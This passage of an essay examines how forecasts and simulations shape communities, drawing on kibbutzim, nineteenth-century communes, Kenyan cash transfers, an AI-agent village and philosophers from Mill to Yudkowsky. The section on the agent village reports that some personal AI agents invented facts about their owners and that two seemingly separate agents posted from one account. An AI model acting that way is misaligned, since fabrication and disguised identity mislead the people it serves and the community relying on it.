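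Perdomo calls forecasts that merely match outcomes "often undesirable", though the proof shows only that they can be. How often they are undesirable depends on how people respond. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain that a forecaster can reduce errors either by learning how people behave or by steering them towards more predictable behaviour. Someone who looks only at the size of the errors can't tell which has happened.

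### Looping effects

The fixed-point argument assumes that the response stays the same while the forecaster looks for the right number. The philosopher Ian Hacking described cases where the response changes. When experts classify people in a new way, those people may see themselves differently and change how they behave. The experts then have to revise the classification, and people may respond to the revision too. Hacking called these looping effects. One of his main examples was multiple personality. As the diagnosis spread in the United States from the 1970s, patients began to show more personalities than earlier patients had, and doctors came to expect this.

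A simulation could start a similar loop in the village by sorting applicants into contributors and free riders. An applicant who learns he was predicted to be a free rider may work harder to prove the founders wrong, or he may see no point in trying. If those labeled free riders band together to demand that work be counted differently, the original categories may no longer describe anyone well.

Theories can have similar effects. Biggs gives the example of Marxism, which predicts that capitalism will end in revolution. If enough people believe the theory, they may start one. Likewise, villagers who have read that equal sharing makes people shirk may expect their neighbours to shirk, and so work less themselves. The theory would then seem correct, even though the villagers might otherwise have worked hard.

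Even a correct forecast can change how people respond to the next one. In the earlier example, half the people ignored the forecast, and the correct forecast was about 59 per cent. Suppose the founders announce this figure and gain everyone's trust when it proves right. If they announce 59 per cent again for a second commune the next year, everyone believes them and only about 43 per cent join.

Looping has limits, because a label changes people only if they hear it and care about it, and no label will change how much food a villager needs. Researchers can also update a simulation as people change. But if they can do so only after new behaviour appears, the simulation will lag behind the people it is supposed to predict.

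Reports about real communities cause the same difficulty. If newspapers report that the first village lost half its members, a second may struggle to find recruits and fail partly for that reason. Observers who count the second failure as independent evidence will then be too pessimistic about income sharing. The report can't have caused the first village's losses, though, because it came after them.

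### Keeping the forecast secret

Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished public forecasts from private ones, which do not affect events. A researcher testing a simulation should therefore not publish its forecast when the village opens, because the villagers might read it and react. She could instead leave a sealed copy with someone outside the village and open it after five years, so that nobody could accuse her of changing the forecast afterwards.

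Keeping the forecast private is a good way to test a simulation, but the forecast can still change the outcome if someone acts on it. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, distinguishes people's reaction to a public forecast from their reaction to how someone treats them because of a private one. If a council sees a private forecast that the village will probably fail and refuses it land, the villagers will react to the refusal, even if they never hear about the forecast.

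Hospitals already face this problem. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes models that estimate a patient's risk of death. When the estimate is high, doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient may die as a result. The forecast can fulfil itself even if the patient doesn't know about it. Similarly, if a model predicts that a borrower will default, a bank can cause the default by charging the borrower more.

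A sealed forecast also cannot help people decide whether to join the village, although they will bear the loss if it fails. Nor can it replace Mill's experiments in living, because he wanted everyone to learn from the results. If only officials or investors could see the forecast, they would know things about the villagers that the villagers themselves do not, which raises the question of who should control an accurate model of a population.

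### Publishing the forecast inside the simulation

The founders could instead include the forecast's publication in the simulation. Language-model agents can read an announcement, so the founders could tell them in one run that 10 per cent of people will join, in another that 20 per cent will, and so on. They would plot the results and look for a forecast that matches the outcome it produces. This is an advantage over asking a few experts to guess how the public will react, and it answers Morgenstern's worry about endless corrections.

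Showing the forecast to the simulated agents does not remove the need to know how real people respond to it. The agents would have to believe the forecast as often as people do and react to it as strongly. Opinion surveys will not show whether they do, because most surveys do not tell people what a simulation has predicted about them. A community's founders could find out by giving different forecasts to different groups of real recruits, but that would be an experiment on people.

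When the simulation finds several forecasts that would each come true if announced, the founders also have to decide which future to bring about. Fybish and Susnjak discuss two attitudes to this influence, both of which Khosrowi finds unsatisfactory. Forecasters who welcome it may let their own values shape the model and lose credibility, while those who try to cancel it out may give up a chance to do good. The founders could avoid some of these problems by publishing all of these forecasts, though people would then have to guess which one others would act on.

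A simulation of a village also produces much more than a number. Suppose it shows bitter quarrels about holidays in the third year, and the villagers avoid them by agreeing on a rota before they move in. The founders would be pleased that the forecast turned out wrong. Hospitals use forecasts in the same way when they identify patients likely to be readmitted and offer them extra care to prevent it.

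The founders need a standard other than accuracy for judging a warning like this. The rota may have prevented the quarrels, or the villagers may not have quarrelled even without it. To find out, researchers would need to take many villages, give the warning to some chosen at random, and withhold it from the rest.

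## What communities have shown by being tried

The best-known trial of voluntary income sharing took place on the Israeli kibbutzim. The first, Degania, opened near the Sea of Galilee in 1910, and most of the others date from the 1930s and 1940s. Members received equal shares whatever work they did, owned no private property and ate together in a dining hall. Their children lived in separate houses, grouped by age. The founders hoped this life would produce people who cared more about the group than about themselves.

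A century later there were 268 kibbutzim, with 120,000 members. Researchers can compare many communities that began with similar rules, so the kibbutzim are much better evidence than a single village, even though nobody designed them as an experiment.

### Equal shares on the kibbutz

The kibbutzim shared equally for decades, and for many years their members lived better than the average Israeli. Yet economists have standard reasons to expect equal sharing to fail. The most productive members can earn more elsewhere, people who would earn little elsewhere have the most to gain by joining, and selfish members have little reason to work hard.

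The economist Ran Abramitzky explains equal sharing in the kibbutz partly as insurance. The founders were young, and nobody could tell who would turn out to be strong or skilled. Malaria could keep half of a kibbutz's workers in bed on a given day. A founder might agree to equal shares out of caution, since she could easily be the one who fell ill.

The insurance that a kibbutz provides by sharing income is worth less to members who learn that they could earn more elsewhere. Abramitzky followed 1,577 people who lived on a kibbutz in 1983 and found that 343 of them, or 22 per cent, had left by 1995. Educated and skilled members were more likely to leave. Educated and skilled people in other Israeli villages were also more likely to move to cities, but the difference was larger on the kibbutzim. Overall, though, kibbutz members were less likely to leave than other villagers, so the standard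 argument was a poor guide to how many would leave, even though it was right about which members would.

Kibbutzim kept members partly by making it expensive to leave. Abramitzky notes in Stanford Magazine that members who leave keep their skills but lose their house and their share of common property, such as the swimming pool. Suppose an engineer receives $60 a day from her kibbutz and could earn $100 outside, or $10,000 more over a year of 250 working days. If it would cost her $12,000 a year to replace her house and everything else the kibbutz provides, she stays. If the kibbutz becomes poorer and replacing what it provides would cost only $7,000 a year, she leaves, even though the sharing rule has not changed.

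In the late 1980s many kibbutzim became poorer because they had borrowed heavily and could not easily repay. The crisis hit some much harder than others. In *The Limits of Equality*, Abramitzky used these differences to show that wealthier kibbutzim lost fewer members and kept more of their equality. This evidence is weaker than random assignment would provide, since a kibbutz that borrowed recklessly may have had other problems too.

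Israel's new technology companies were raising the pay that skilled kibbutz members could get elsewhere, and belief in socialism was fading, especially among those born on a kibbutz, who had never chosen that life. From the late 1990s, most kibbutzim began letting members keep part of their earnings and pooling the rest as a safety net. By 2004, only about 15 per cent still shared everything equally. Kibbutzim in the more socialist of the two main federations were almost 20 percentage points more likely to do so, which suggests that ideology mattered as well as pay.

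This history is most useful for forecasting. A simulation built in 1910 could have included outside wages and the cost of leaving, and correctly predicted that the most able members would be the most likely to leave. Predicting how long equal sharing would last would also have required knowing how fast the founders' convictions would fade in their children and grandchildren, which no record from 1910 could show. Researchers could now estimate this from the kibbutzim and use it to simulate other communes. They would have to be careful, because the figures on who left cover only 12 years of a much longer history, as a review of Abramitzky's book *The Mystery of the Kibbutz* points out, and those years included the debt crisis.

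The end of equal pay also produced evidence on whether rules change what people want. Kibbutzim brought in market wages at different times, and a researcher surveyed members' attitudes every year for 25 years. *Capitalism with Compassion* (2021) reports that support for free-market policies rose after the reform. If attitudes had changed only because Israel as a whole was changing, they would have changed just as much in kibbutzim that had not yet reformed. Still, a kibbutz may have reformed just as its members were losing patience with equal pay, so the timing is good evidence but not conclusive. A simulation whose agents have fixed preferences could not have produced such a change.

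### Children who grew up together

Most kibbutz children slept, ate and studied in groups of about 15, and spent two to four hours each afternoon with their parents. The founders expected this to teach cooperation and to free women from their traditional role. Most kibbutzim began to give up the children's houses in the late 1970s, and none still had them by the early 1990s, according to *Incest Avoidance, the Incest Taboo, and Social Cohesion* (Shor and Simchai, 2009). Much of the pressure to close them came from parents, many of whom had grown up in the houses and wanted their own children at home at night.

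Kibbutz members who had grown up in children's houses decided against raising their own children in them. Their judgement, rather than any figures for output or cost, settled the question. They were also richer than the founders and had larger homes, so the decision did not depend only on what they thought of the houses. A simulation would have needed agents that thought like adults raised in a children's house to reach the same result. In 1910 there were no such adults to interview, and the founders would have been a poor substitute because they had grown up in ordinary families.

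The children's houses also led to a discovery unrelated to the founders' aims. In 1971 the anthropologist Joseph Shepher examined records of 2,769 married couples from 211 kibbutzim and found that only 14 couples came from the same peer group. None of those 14 had spent all of their first six years together. Shepher took this as support for the Finnish scholar Edward Westermarck's 1891 proposal that people who live closely together from early childhood develop a sexual aversion to one another. Such an aversion would deter incest between siblings even without a rule against it.

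By the 1960s hardly any social scientists accepted Westermarck's idea, so the finding surprised many people. It was not a confounding result in Morgan's sense, because his theory had predicted it 80 years earlier.

The finding's meaning depends on how many such marriages we should expect by chance. If each person has six peers of the opposite sex, knows 150 other possible partners and chooses a spouse at random from all of them, about 4 per cent of marriages, or 106 of Shepher's couples, would be between peers. But nearly everyone left for military service before marrying. If they met 1,200 other possible partners, chance alone would produce 14 marriages between peers, the same number that Shepher found. In *The Westermarck Hypothesis and the Israeli Kibbutzim*, Shor (2015) describes a reanalysis by Hartung, who concluded that Shepher's figure was close to what one would expect given the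 supply of other partners.

Marriage records also cannot show whom people wanted. Shor and Simchai therefore interviewed 60 people who had spent at least their first six years in the communal system. More than half remembered being moderately or strongly attracted to at least one peer, and only two remembered feeling any aversion. Most had not acted on the attraction. Many said the kibbutz frowned on romances within the group, and that a failed one would have been awkward because the group had to keep living together. People from close-knit groups were less likely to report attraction.

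This is a serious challenge to Westermarck, but some interviewees were describing feelings from half a century earlier, and the interviewers knew what they were hoping to find. Shor concedes that the interviews did not compare attraction to peers with attraction to outsiders, so growing up together may still have weakened attraction between peers. Critics also objected that many of the interviewees had grown up when the system was already becoming less strict. Shor and Simchai replied in *Exposing the Myth of Sexual Aversion in the Israeli Kibbutzim* (2012) that everyone in their sample had slept, eaten and showered communally.

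In a later survey of 49 people by Lieberman and Lobel, men found the idea of sex with a peer less appealing the longer they had lived with her, while women found it more appealing. Shor now doubts that the kibbutz is the ideal natural experiment many scholars took it for, because the children both lived closely together and learned that the community disapproved of romances between them, and either could have kept them apart.

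A rule-based model could reproduce the missing marriages with a rule for aversion, a rule for disapproval or a large supply of other partners. As with the models of Long House Valley, a good match would not show which of these was the actual cause. The main advantage of the kibbutzim was that couples married and registered their marriages for their own reasons, so the evidence already existed when Shepher thought to look for it. A simulation would have contained that evidence only if its designer had let the agents grow up and marry, and a designer interested in equal pay might easily have left that out.

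### American communes and New Harmony

Americans founded so many communes in the nineteenth century that researchers can compare those that lasted with those that did not. In *Cooperation and Commune Longevity*, Sosis and Bressler (2003) tested the idea that costly religious requirements help a group cooperate. They collected historical data on 83 of these communes, including the taboos, rituals and other sacrifices each demanded of its members.

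Every commune has to stop people from living off the work of others. A strict rule, such as a vow of celibacy, can help because someone who shares the faith may accept it willingly, while someone who only wants free meals is less likely to. Suppose 100 people apply to join, half of them sincere and half hoping for an easy life. If the rule deters 40 of the idlers and 10 of the sincere applicants, 40 of the remaining 50 are sincere, so the share who can be trusted to work rises from 50 to 80 per cent.

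Sosis and Bressler found that religious communes tended to outlast secular ones, and that the more a religious commune demanded of its members, the longer it tended to survive. Among secular communes, demanding more made no clear difference, even though a rule that drives away idlers should help a socialist commune as much as a religious one. A simulation that included only this screening effect would have predicted a benefit for both. The record of real communes shows that a modeller would also need some reason why a sacrifice for God binds people together more than a sacrifice for equality does.

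Founders can use the comparison to forecast how long a new commune will last, but it does not prove that strict rules keep communes alive. The communes chose their own rules, and a group whose members are already devoted can demand more without losing them. Devotion could therefore explain both the strictness and the survival. Survival also does not show that a commune is good for its members, who may stay because they have given up everything they could have lived on elsewhere.

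Two very different communities occupied the same Indiana town in succession. The Harmony Society, a German religious group that practised celibacy, built it in 1814 and prospered there for ten years. Robert Owen bought the town in 1825, renamed it New Harmony and opened it to almost anyone. Hundreds of people came, but too few were farmers or skilled craftsmen, and Owen was away for much of the first year. The members adopted equal sharing in 1826, argued over one constitution after another and split into smaller communities. By 1827 the experiment was over. The Harmony Society, which had moved to Pennsylvania, lasted until 1905.

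Owen had been confident because of New Lanark, the Scottish mill town he had run at a large profit. Schliesser (2024), in *On Robert Owen and the History of Experiments in Living*, notes that Owen presented New Lanark as an experiment and called its principles "applicable to all times, persons, and circumstances", but published neither his methods nor his data. His results did not transfer to New Harmony, Indiana, even with Owen in charge. At New Lanark he had employed people who needed their wages, while the settlers at New Harmony were volunteers who could argue with him or leave.

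Former members disagreed about why New Harmony failed. Robert Owen's son, Robert Dale Owen, thought equal pay had driven out the most capable members, while Josiah Warren, who later became an anarchist, thought the community had stifled people's individuality. One failure can't settle that dispute, but it is enough to refute Robert Owen's claim that his principles would work for anyone, anywhere, at any time.

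Researchers could rerun a simulated New Harmony with unequal pay or more farmers. But this would settle the dispute about why the community failed only if the simulated settlers minded equal pay and the loss of individuality as much as the real ones did.

### Cash for some villages and not others

When communities choose their own rules, researchers can't be sure whether the rules or the people made the difference. A lottery solves this problem. *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers* (Egger, Haushofer and colleagues, 2022) studied 653 villages in western Kenya, where the charity GiveDirectly gave about $1,000 each to more than 10,500 poor households in villages chosen by lottery. Each household's payment equalled three-quarters of such a household's annual spending, and together the payments came to more than 15 per cent of annual economic output in the villages that received them.

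The researchers divided the area into groups of neighbouring villages. They randomly assigned each group to have either two-thirds or one-third of its villages receive payments, then randomly chose which villages those would be.

A single draw to choose which villages received money could have misled Egger and colleagues. Suppose spending rises by $100 per household in the villages that receive money and by $80 in nearby villages, because shopkeepers there gain customers. Someone who compared the two would conclude that the payments had raised spending by only $20. Because some areas received much less money than others, the researchers could also measure the gains of people who lived near recipients but received nothing.

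Eighteen months after the payments began, households that had received none were spending 13 per cent more than they would have without them, about the same increase as among recipients. Most of the extra income came from wages. Prices rose by 0.1 per cent on average, and by less than 1 per cent even when payments peaked. Each dollar given away raised local economic activity by about $2.50.

An earlier simulation of cash payments in rural Kenya predicted that each dollar paid would generate between $1.60 and $1.90 of extra economic activity. On about $10.5 million of payments, that comes to $17–20 million, compared with the $26 million that Egger and colleagues estimated from the real payments. The simulation correctly predicted that the money would multiply, but underestimated by how much. The size of the gap is uncertain because Egger and colleagues had only partial data for the months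 just after people were paid.

They tentatively suggest that many small businesses had time to spare. The typical shop or workshop had one worker, and businesses outside farming averaged fewer than two customers an hour. A miller who spends most of the day waiting can grind twice as much grain without hiring anyone or raising his price. A simulation that included this idle time might have been more accurate. A survey could have measured it in advance, but only if somebody had suspected that it mattered.

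This is the strongest evidence from any of the cases so far, and it supports forecasting. Researchers knew beforehand that they wanted to measure prices and the effects on neighbours, and wrote down how they would analyse the data. Those written plans also make it less worrying that one member of the team chaired GiveDirectly's board. The results may not hold everywhere, because the area is more than four times as densely populated as Kenya as a whole and the money came from foreign donors. If a government taxed the same villages to pay for the transfers, the taxes could cancel out the neighbours' gains from trade.

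The Kenyan villagers received some money and went on living much as before, under the same rules about work and property. The trial was a cleaner experiment than the kibbutz partly because the villagers had to change their lives much less than kibbutz members did.

### A month with personal AI agents

Edge Esmeralda 2026 was closer to what Mill had in mind, although it lasted only four weeks. People interested in technology, science and art lived and worked together in this temporary village, which opened in Healdsburg, California, on 30 May. The organisers offered residents personal AI agents that could consult the calendar, sign them up for events and negotiate introductions with other residents' agents.

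Before the village opened, Edge Esmeralda (2026) explained what the organisers hoped to learn that they could not learn from a simulation such as Smallville. Smallville's characters were fictional, whereas the village's agents would act for real people who shared meals and had to live with the consequences. The organisers also predicted in writing that residents with active agents would make more new acquaintances than those with idle ones, and that people would hand over practical chores sooner than relationships. They expected agents to begin bargaining with one another, and some to do things their owners would not approve of.

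The organisers' account, Cosmos Institute's *We Gave a Village Personal AI Agents. Here's What Happened*, reports that 239 agents took part. At first residents mainly asked them practical questions, such as where dinner was, which fits the second prediction. The matching system identified 9,688 possible connections and suggested 572 of them to the people concerned. In 147 cases, both people accepted and started chatting. The agents typically negotiated these matches in about five seconds, and the people then took 20 hours to agree.

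These figures do not test the first prediction. The account does not compare these residents with residents whose agents were idle, so nobody can tell how many of the 147 pairs would have met anyway. It also does not show how many of the chats led to a friendship or a project.

The village was much better at discovery. One resident built a public forum where agents wrote 469 posts and worked on a constitution, and others built games and virtual worlds for the agents to enter. About 20 residents wrote policies telling their agents how to negotiate, though nobody had suggested it. The organisers had hoped to find a partner for a small community fund. 82 AI personas created by residents divided $10,000 among projects that included a sauna and a bucket hat made from recycled fishing nets. Those residents never confirmed the final allocation.

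Other surprises were unwelcome. The set-up software failed on stage when dozens of people tried to use it at once. Some agents invented facts about their owners, and the agents together used up the credits that paid for their language models. Residents didn't have time for all the promising invitations they received. Huxiu also reports two incidents from the forum. On 13 June, two apparently separate agents turned out to be posting from the same account. Five days later, an agent proposed packaging the forum's discussions for profit, and others objected that this would turn a community into a content business.

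A simple simulation could have predicted the shortage of credits from just the budget and a realistic number of requests. Suppose the shared budget covers 10,000 requests a day. If 239 agents make 40 requests each, they use 9,560. If each makes five more, they need 10,755, and some residents' agents stop working even though none has made an unreasonable number of requests. To predict the flood of invitations, the simulation would also need the number of evenings people have free.

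A simulation could produce the forum and the games only if its residents could write software and were free to do so. Language-model agents can write software and would probably build something, but what they built would not show what the real residents would have wanted enough to spend a holiday making.

The village provides limited evidence about other places. Its residents had bought tickets to an event that attracts people who like to build things, and a month is short enough for novelty to sustain their interest. The account quotes one resident who was "completely addicted" to asking the bot instead of reading instructions, and mentions that other people found their agents frustrating. Because the organisers chose the quotations, we can learn little from them about how most residents judged the experience. For the next village, the organisers want to make a comparison they lacked this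 time, between activities led by people, activities led by agents with people's approval, and a mixture of the two.

### What better design can mend

Choosing members by lottery can help show a community's effect on them, even when they all volunteered. Suppose the members of an income-sharing village rate their lives at 7.5 out of 10 on average, compared with 6.5 for the general public. Sharing may have made them happier, or cheerful people may have been keener to join. If 400 people apply for 200 places and the founders choose by lot, they can compare the members with the 200 who missed out. If the unsuccessful applicants also rate their lives at 7.5, the village has probably made no difference. The founders should wait a while before asking, since people who have just lost a lottery may be disappointed.

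The lottery would not show how the village would suit people who never applied. Researchers could pay a more varied group to try it, but people paid to share their income may not behave like people who believe in sharing. No design can remove this problem entirely, because joining by choice is part of the way of life that Mill wanted people to test.

A lottery for places in one village also can't separate the effect of sharing from the effects of the village's soil, its leaders or a feud. Researchers need many villages to do that. The founders of 20 villages could draw lots to decide which ten share all their income and which ten share half. If such accidents typically move a single village's average working week by six hours, the difference between the two groups would be uncertain by about 2.7 hours. An effect of eight hours would be clear, but a difference of two could easily be due to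 chance. Interviewing every villager twice as often would hardly reduce this uncertainty, because it comes from differences between villages.

Better records would cost much less. Owen published no data on New Lanark, and the organisers of the agent village reported on their own project. Founders could instead register each community on the day it opens, publish its rules and let outsiders collect the data. Researchers would then also know about communities that collapsed before anyone wrote about them.

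A well-recorded result may still depend on local conditions, so researchers have to repeat the trial in different places. If income sharing works in a village with good land and fails in one with poor land, they learn that its success may depend on the land, which they could not have learned from either village alone.

The hardest problem to fix is that some effects take a long time to appear. Equal sharing on the kibbutzim came under the most strain when the members were people born there. Even a perfectly designed five-year trial of Degania would have ended in 1915, before any child born there was old enough to decide whether to stay.

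## Who can judge a way of life

When the first children born at the kibbutz Degania grew up, they decided whether to stay. Their decisions affected the figures for how long kibbutzim last, but they were also judgments of the way of life there. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone can judge a way of life without living it.

### Mill's crisis as an experiment

Mill's father brought him up on the ideas of the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who held that pleasure is the only good and that one pleasure is better than another only if there is more of it. In his *Autobiography*, Mill describes asking himself at 20 whether he would be happy if all the reforms he was working for came about at once. He realised he would not, and fell into a depression. He credited his recovery partly to Wordsworth's poems.

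*John Stuart Mill and Experiments in Living* (Anderson, 1991) treats Mill's life as an experiment whose result counted against Bentham. People use a conception of the good, a view of what is worth wanting, to make sense of their lives. Mill had lived by Bentham's since childhood, but when he broke down, he could not use it to understand why or to recover. He did better with the view that some pleasures are higher than others because they involve recognising something excellent, such as beauty or nobility. For Anderson, the crucial test of a conception of the good is whether the person living by it finds it "personally compelling" and can use it to understand and resolve a crisis.

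A follower of Bentham could reply that Mill was overworked, or that Wordsworth gave him more pleasure than economics did, and Mill's life alone can't rule out either explanation. But Anderson's test is which view let Mill understand himself and carry on, and he was best placed to know that. The result is therefore much stronger evidence about what suited Mill than about what would suit anyone else.

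A simulation of the young Mill, built from his letters and articles, might have predicted his breakdown and even suggested poetry, but he would still have had to read the poems himself and find that they helped.

Schliesser notes that this kind of test is first-personal, and contrasts it with Robert Owen's experiment at New Lanark. Owen himself decided what counted as success there, including higher output, less crime and more generosity. Residents learned his principles from a very early age, so their approval of New Lanark would have been weak evidence in its favour. Mill's father had trained him in much the same way, which makes it more telling that Mill came to reject what he had learned.

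Experiments in living can also be collective. Schliesser discusses the philosopher Ryan Muldoon, who reads Mill as wanting people with different values to keep discovering new ways of living together. The income-sharing village fits this description, but its members may disagree about how well it has gone. If 150 of the 200 are delighted and 50 are miserable, a simulation could predict their average contentment exactly, but that average would describe hardly any of them.

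### When outsiders think the experiment has failed

The villagers may be content while their neighbours are sure they have made a terrible mistake. In *When Experiments in Living Go Awry*, Swan (2007) asks what Mill would allow the neighbours to do about it. In Swan's example, John openly takes up a practice that most of his small town considers immoral, though it harms nobody else. Some residents want to bang pots and pans outside his house, and others want the whole town to shun him until he stops. A few plan to talk to him, and the rest will quietly avoid him and advise their friends to do the same.

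Mill would forbid the first two responses as coercion and allow the other two. But if enough people separately avoid John, he may be as isolated as if they had organised a boycott, and may give in just as quickly. Swan concludes that the test is whether the neighbours respect John's ability to make up his own mind, by arguing honestly and leaving the decision to him, and not how much their actions affect him. A neighbour who gives John false information still respects him if she sincerely believes it, but not if she knows it is false and uses it because she knows it will work on him. Swan admits that this reading lets neighbours put more pressure on people like John than Mill's followers usually accept.

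Simulations make the second kind of neighbour more dangerous. A council that wanted to close the village could build an agent from each member's interviews, try a thousand arguments on it, and send the real member whichever one made the agent leave. Even if every argument were true, the council would be choosing arguments for their effect on the member, not their importance. Publishing a forecast, along with how often such forecasts have been wrong, would leave the members much freer to judge for themselves.

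### Choosing a life you have not lived

The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that people sometimes can't judge a life even for themselves until they have started living it. *Précis of “Transformative Experience”* (Paul, 2019) begins with Dracula offering to make you a vampire. Your friends who have accepted say they love being vampires, but that you would have to become one to understand why.

Becoming a vampire would teach you what being one is like, which you could not have learned from descriptions, and it would change what you care about. Paul calls an experience transformative if it does both. Her main real-life example is having a first child.

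Transformative experiences are a problem for the usual theory of rational choice, which 1000-Word Philosophy's *Transformative Experiences* (2025) summarises as choosing the option with the highest expected value. Suppose a teacher is deciding whether to join the income-sharing village. She scores her present life at 60 out of 100. She thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that village life would suit her and a 30 per cent chance that she would hate it, which she scores at 20. She has never lived this life, so she may not know whether one that suited her would be worth 80 or 75. At 80, the expected value of joining is 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 20 = 62, and she should join. At 75, it is 58.5, and she should stay where she is.

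The second change, in what the teacher values, makes matters worse. She now values her privacy and would score a settled life in the village at only 50. After five years there, she might care more about company and score the village at 80 and her old life at 40. She would then be glad she had joined, but if she had stayed away, she would be equally glad of that. Paul's argument gives her no neutral way to decide whether to judge by her present values or by those she would have after joining.

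Joining the village may be less like becoming a vampire than this suggests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes several replies to Paul that would help the teacher. Elizabeth Harman argues that people can learn something about parenthood by helping to bring up a much younger sibling. The teacher may likewise have learned something about communal life by sharing a house with friends or a bank account with a husband. Nathaniel Sharadin points to the ordinary facts about an experience. New parents lose sleep and money, and most people already know what that is like. The teacher can find out how many meetings the village holds and how much spending money she would have.

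Paul replies to Harman that someone with enough similar experience has already had the transformation, so whether an experience is transformative depends on the person. Joining a community might be a much bigger change for someone who has lived alone for 20 years than for someone who grew up in a large family that shared everything.

Other critics blame our imaginations. Amy Kind thinks that people can gradually work up from familiar experiences to imagining unfamiliar ones, and that some are better at it than others. Nomy Arpaly thinks we often fail to imagine unfamiliar experiences because the relevant details never occur to us. For example, few people have considered that coffee would be cold by the time it reached a giraffe's stomach.

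If Arpaly is right, simulations could help. A simulated year in the village might show the teacher that she would have to ask a committee for money to visit her sister. She could then use her own reactions, not the agent's, to consider how she would feel about that. This works less well for feelings that depend on her having already changed, such as how much she would mind the committee once its members were her closest friends.

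### Asking the people who joined

The teacher could also ask the members. Paul accepts that people should consider such evidence, but says it "only goes so far", because others can tell you only what the experience was like for them. The vampires' testimony has a further problem, since Dracula's bite may have changed what they want. Living in the village may likewise have taught its members to like it. But working for wages also shapes what people want, so the teacher has the same reason to distrust friends who tell her to stay where she is.

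A visitor judging a community should also ask the people who left. Suppose 100 people have joined over the years and 60 are still there. Of those 60, 54 are glad they joined, as are 8 of the 40 who left. A visitor who spoke only to current members would find that 90 per cent were glad, but the figure for everyone who joined is 62 per cent.

Even the true figure may not apply to the teacher. Sarah Moss, another philosopher, makes this point using childbirth. Suppose half of all mothers describe it as miraculous, but only a tenth of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who might decline one doesn't know whether her chance is 50 per cent. In the village, people who used to live alone might be much less happy than the rest. The teacher can ask about them separately, but each characteristic she adds leaves fewer people to learn from. Of the 100 who joined, perhaps 12 had lived alone, and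 only one of those was a teacher.

This shows that she can't be sure of her chances. She still has to decide, though, and a rough figure is better than none. Decision theorists such as Richard Pettigrew have made a similar reply to Paul. If the teacher doesn't know how much she would value village life, she can treat that as one more uncertainty. For example, she could give equal chances to scores of 75 and 85 for a life that suited her, and use the average, 80. The statistics about past members are a reasonable source for those chances, even though she can't learn from them what the life would feel like.

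Even a simulation of the teacher alone, rather than of a group, would probably not solve Moss's problem, because researchers would have to build it from interviews conducted before she joined. To forecast her verdict, the agent would have to predict how five years of village life would change her. Park and colleagues' agents did badly at predicting what people would do with real money, even though that task didn't involve forecasting years ahead.

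Paul's book also offers a way to choose rationally without knowing how the life will feel. A person can choose an experience to find out what it is like and who she will become. This fits Mill's volunteers, since an experiment in living is partly an attempt to find these things out. No forecast could replace the village for someone who joined for that reason.

### Letting people leave

The American philosopher Robert Nozick argues that because people differ, there should be many communities. In the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he distinguishes two ways of looking for a good society. With a design device, people work out the best society in advance and then build it. With a filter device, they start with many candidates and remove the bad ones.

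Nozick thought that design would fail because people are too complicated, too different from one another, and able to live together in too many ways for anyone to know enough. According to Essential Scholars (2023), a series of introductions to political and economic thinkers, he listed some 40 people, including Elizabeth Taylor, Socrates, Frank Sinatra and the Buddha, and asked whether one kind of life could be best for all of them.

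Nozick's alternative is a framework in which anyone may found a community and anyone may leave one. Communities that nobody wants to live in lose their members, and the rest survive or change. Nobody needs to know beforehand what makes a community good, because each member only has to judge whether to stay. People can also retry a failed idea if circumstances change. He held that even if one kind of society were best for everyone, this framework would be the best way to find it.

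The filter works badly when people can't easily leave. Suppose two villages have 100 members each. In the first, everyone is free to go with their savings, and 30 do. In the second, 40 would rather live elsewhere, but they would lose their homes if they left, so only 5 go. Judged by how many stay, the second village looks far better, although fewer people want to live there. Communities can also keep their members from learning about alternatives. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Mind the Economy / Justice 79* gives the example of parents who hide other communities from their children for fear that they will leave. Nozick acknowledged that leaving a community after putting down roots is much harder than deciding not to join, and suggested that members could agree in advance on compensation if the rules changed.

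A simulation could help with this problem because researchers can change what members lose by leaving. They could let the simulated members of the second village keep their homes if they left, and count how many did. If 40 left, outsiders would have reason to doubt that the real members were as satisfied as their numbers suggested.

Whether a simulated departure counts as a judgement on the village depends partly on what causes it. In the five-member village, agents left when their share fell below a limit the researcher had set, so their departures just applied the researcher's standard. Nozick thought no one could write such rules well enough. He said people cannot list every exception to a principle in advance, though they can often recognise one when they meet it, so a filter has to leave room for someone to judge each case.

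Language-model agents partly meet this objection. An agent could leave over something no researcher had mentioned, such as how members treated an old friend at a meeting. But its departure only predicts that a real member would find this unbearable, and even a high rate of correct predictions could mislead. Of the kibbutz residents whom Abramitzky followed, 22 per cent left within 12 years, so a simulation in which nobody left would have been right about 78 per cent of them.

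When a woman leaves a real village, her departure provides evidence, but it also means she no longer has to live there, whether or not anyone else thinks her decision wise. If only her simulated counterpart leaves, the real woman still lives in the village or still has to decide whether to join it.

Simulated exits are therefore most useful at the start of Nozick's process, when they could help founders choose which villages to offer people. Nozick would not have let anyone make this step compulsory, because his framework rules out waiting periods and compulsory information programmes for people who want to start a community, and a compulsory simulation would be much the same.

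### Computing the verdict

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a future AI could work out what people would decide if they were wiser, so that they would not have to wait for experience to teach them. He was writing about what a superintelligent AI should do for humanity, but the same idea could apply to the village.

Yudkowsky begins with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Handing Fred box A gives him what he asked for but not what he wanted. Yudkowsky uses the word "volition" for what Fred would choose if he knew where the diamond was.

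The AI would extend this idea to much harder questions, using a detailed model of each person's mind. It would estimate what they would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be, and had matured further in one another's company. In principle, its estimate should match the opinions you would reach if you were given new knowledge, thought for a year, and then let your opinions develop over fifty years. The AI would then look for wishes that people shared, weighing them so that a strong and settled wish among 10 per cent of people could outweigh a weak and confused one among 60 per cent.

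Yudkowsky had two main reasons for the proposal. Slavery once seemed normal to many people, and some of what seems normal now may look just as bad to later generations. An AI that followed today's values exactly would make today's mistakes permanent. He also thought the programmers had no right to impose their morality on everyone else. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the idea, adds that people who disagree about the answer may still agree on how to look for it, as two scientists who disagree about the mass of an electron can agree on an experiment. It also warns that the task is far too difficult to give to the first such AI.

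Some judgements about the village would be as simple as Fred's boxes. A member might want to leave because she wrongly thinks the treasurer is stealing, and she would stay if she knew he wasn't. An AI could work this out, but showing her the accounts would be enough.

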